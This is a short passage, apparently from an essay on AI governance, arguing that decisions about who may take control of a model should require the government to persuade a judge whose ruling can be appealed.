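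Voters cannot blame a president for a secret trade like the one at Larkfield, but a veto holder who answers to nobody could make the same trade. For the most serious decisions, such as who may take control of a model, it is probably better to require the government to persuade a judge. Elected officials would still be responsible for making the request, and the judge would have to explain the ruling, which a higher court could overturn.
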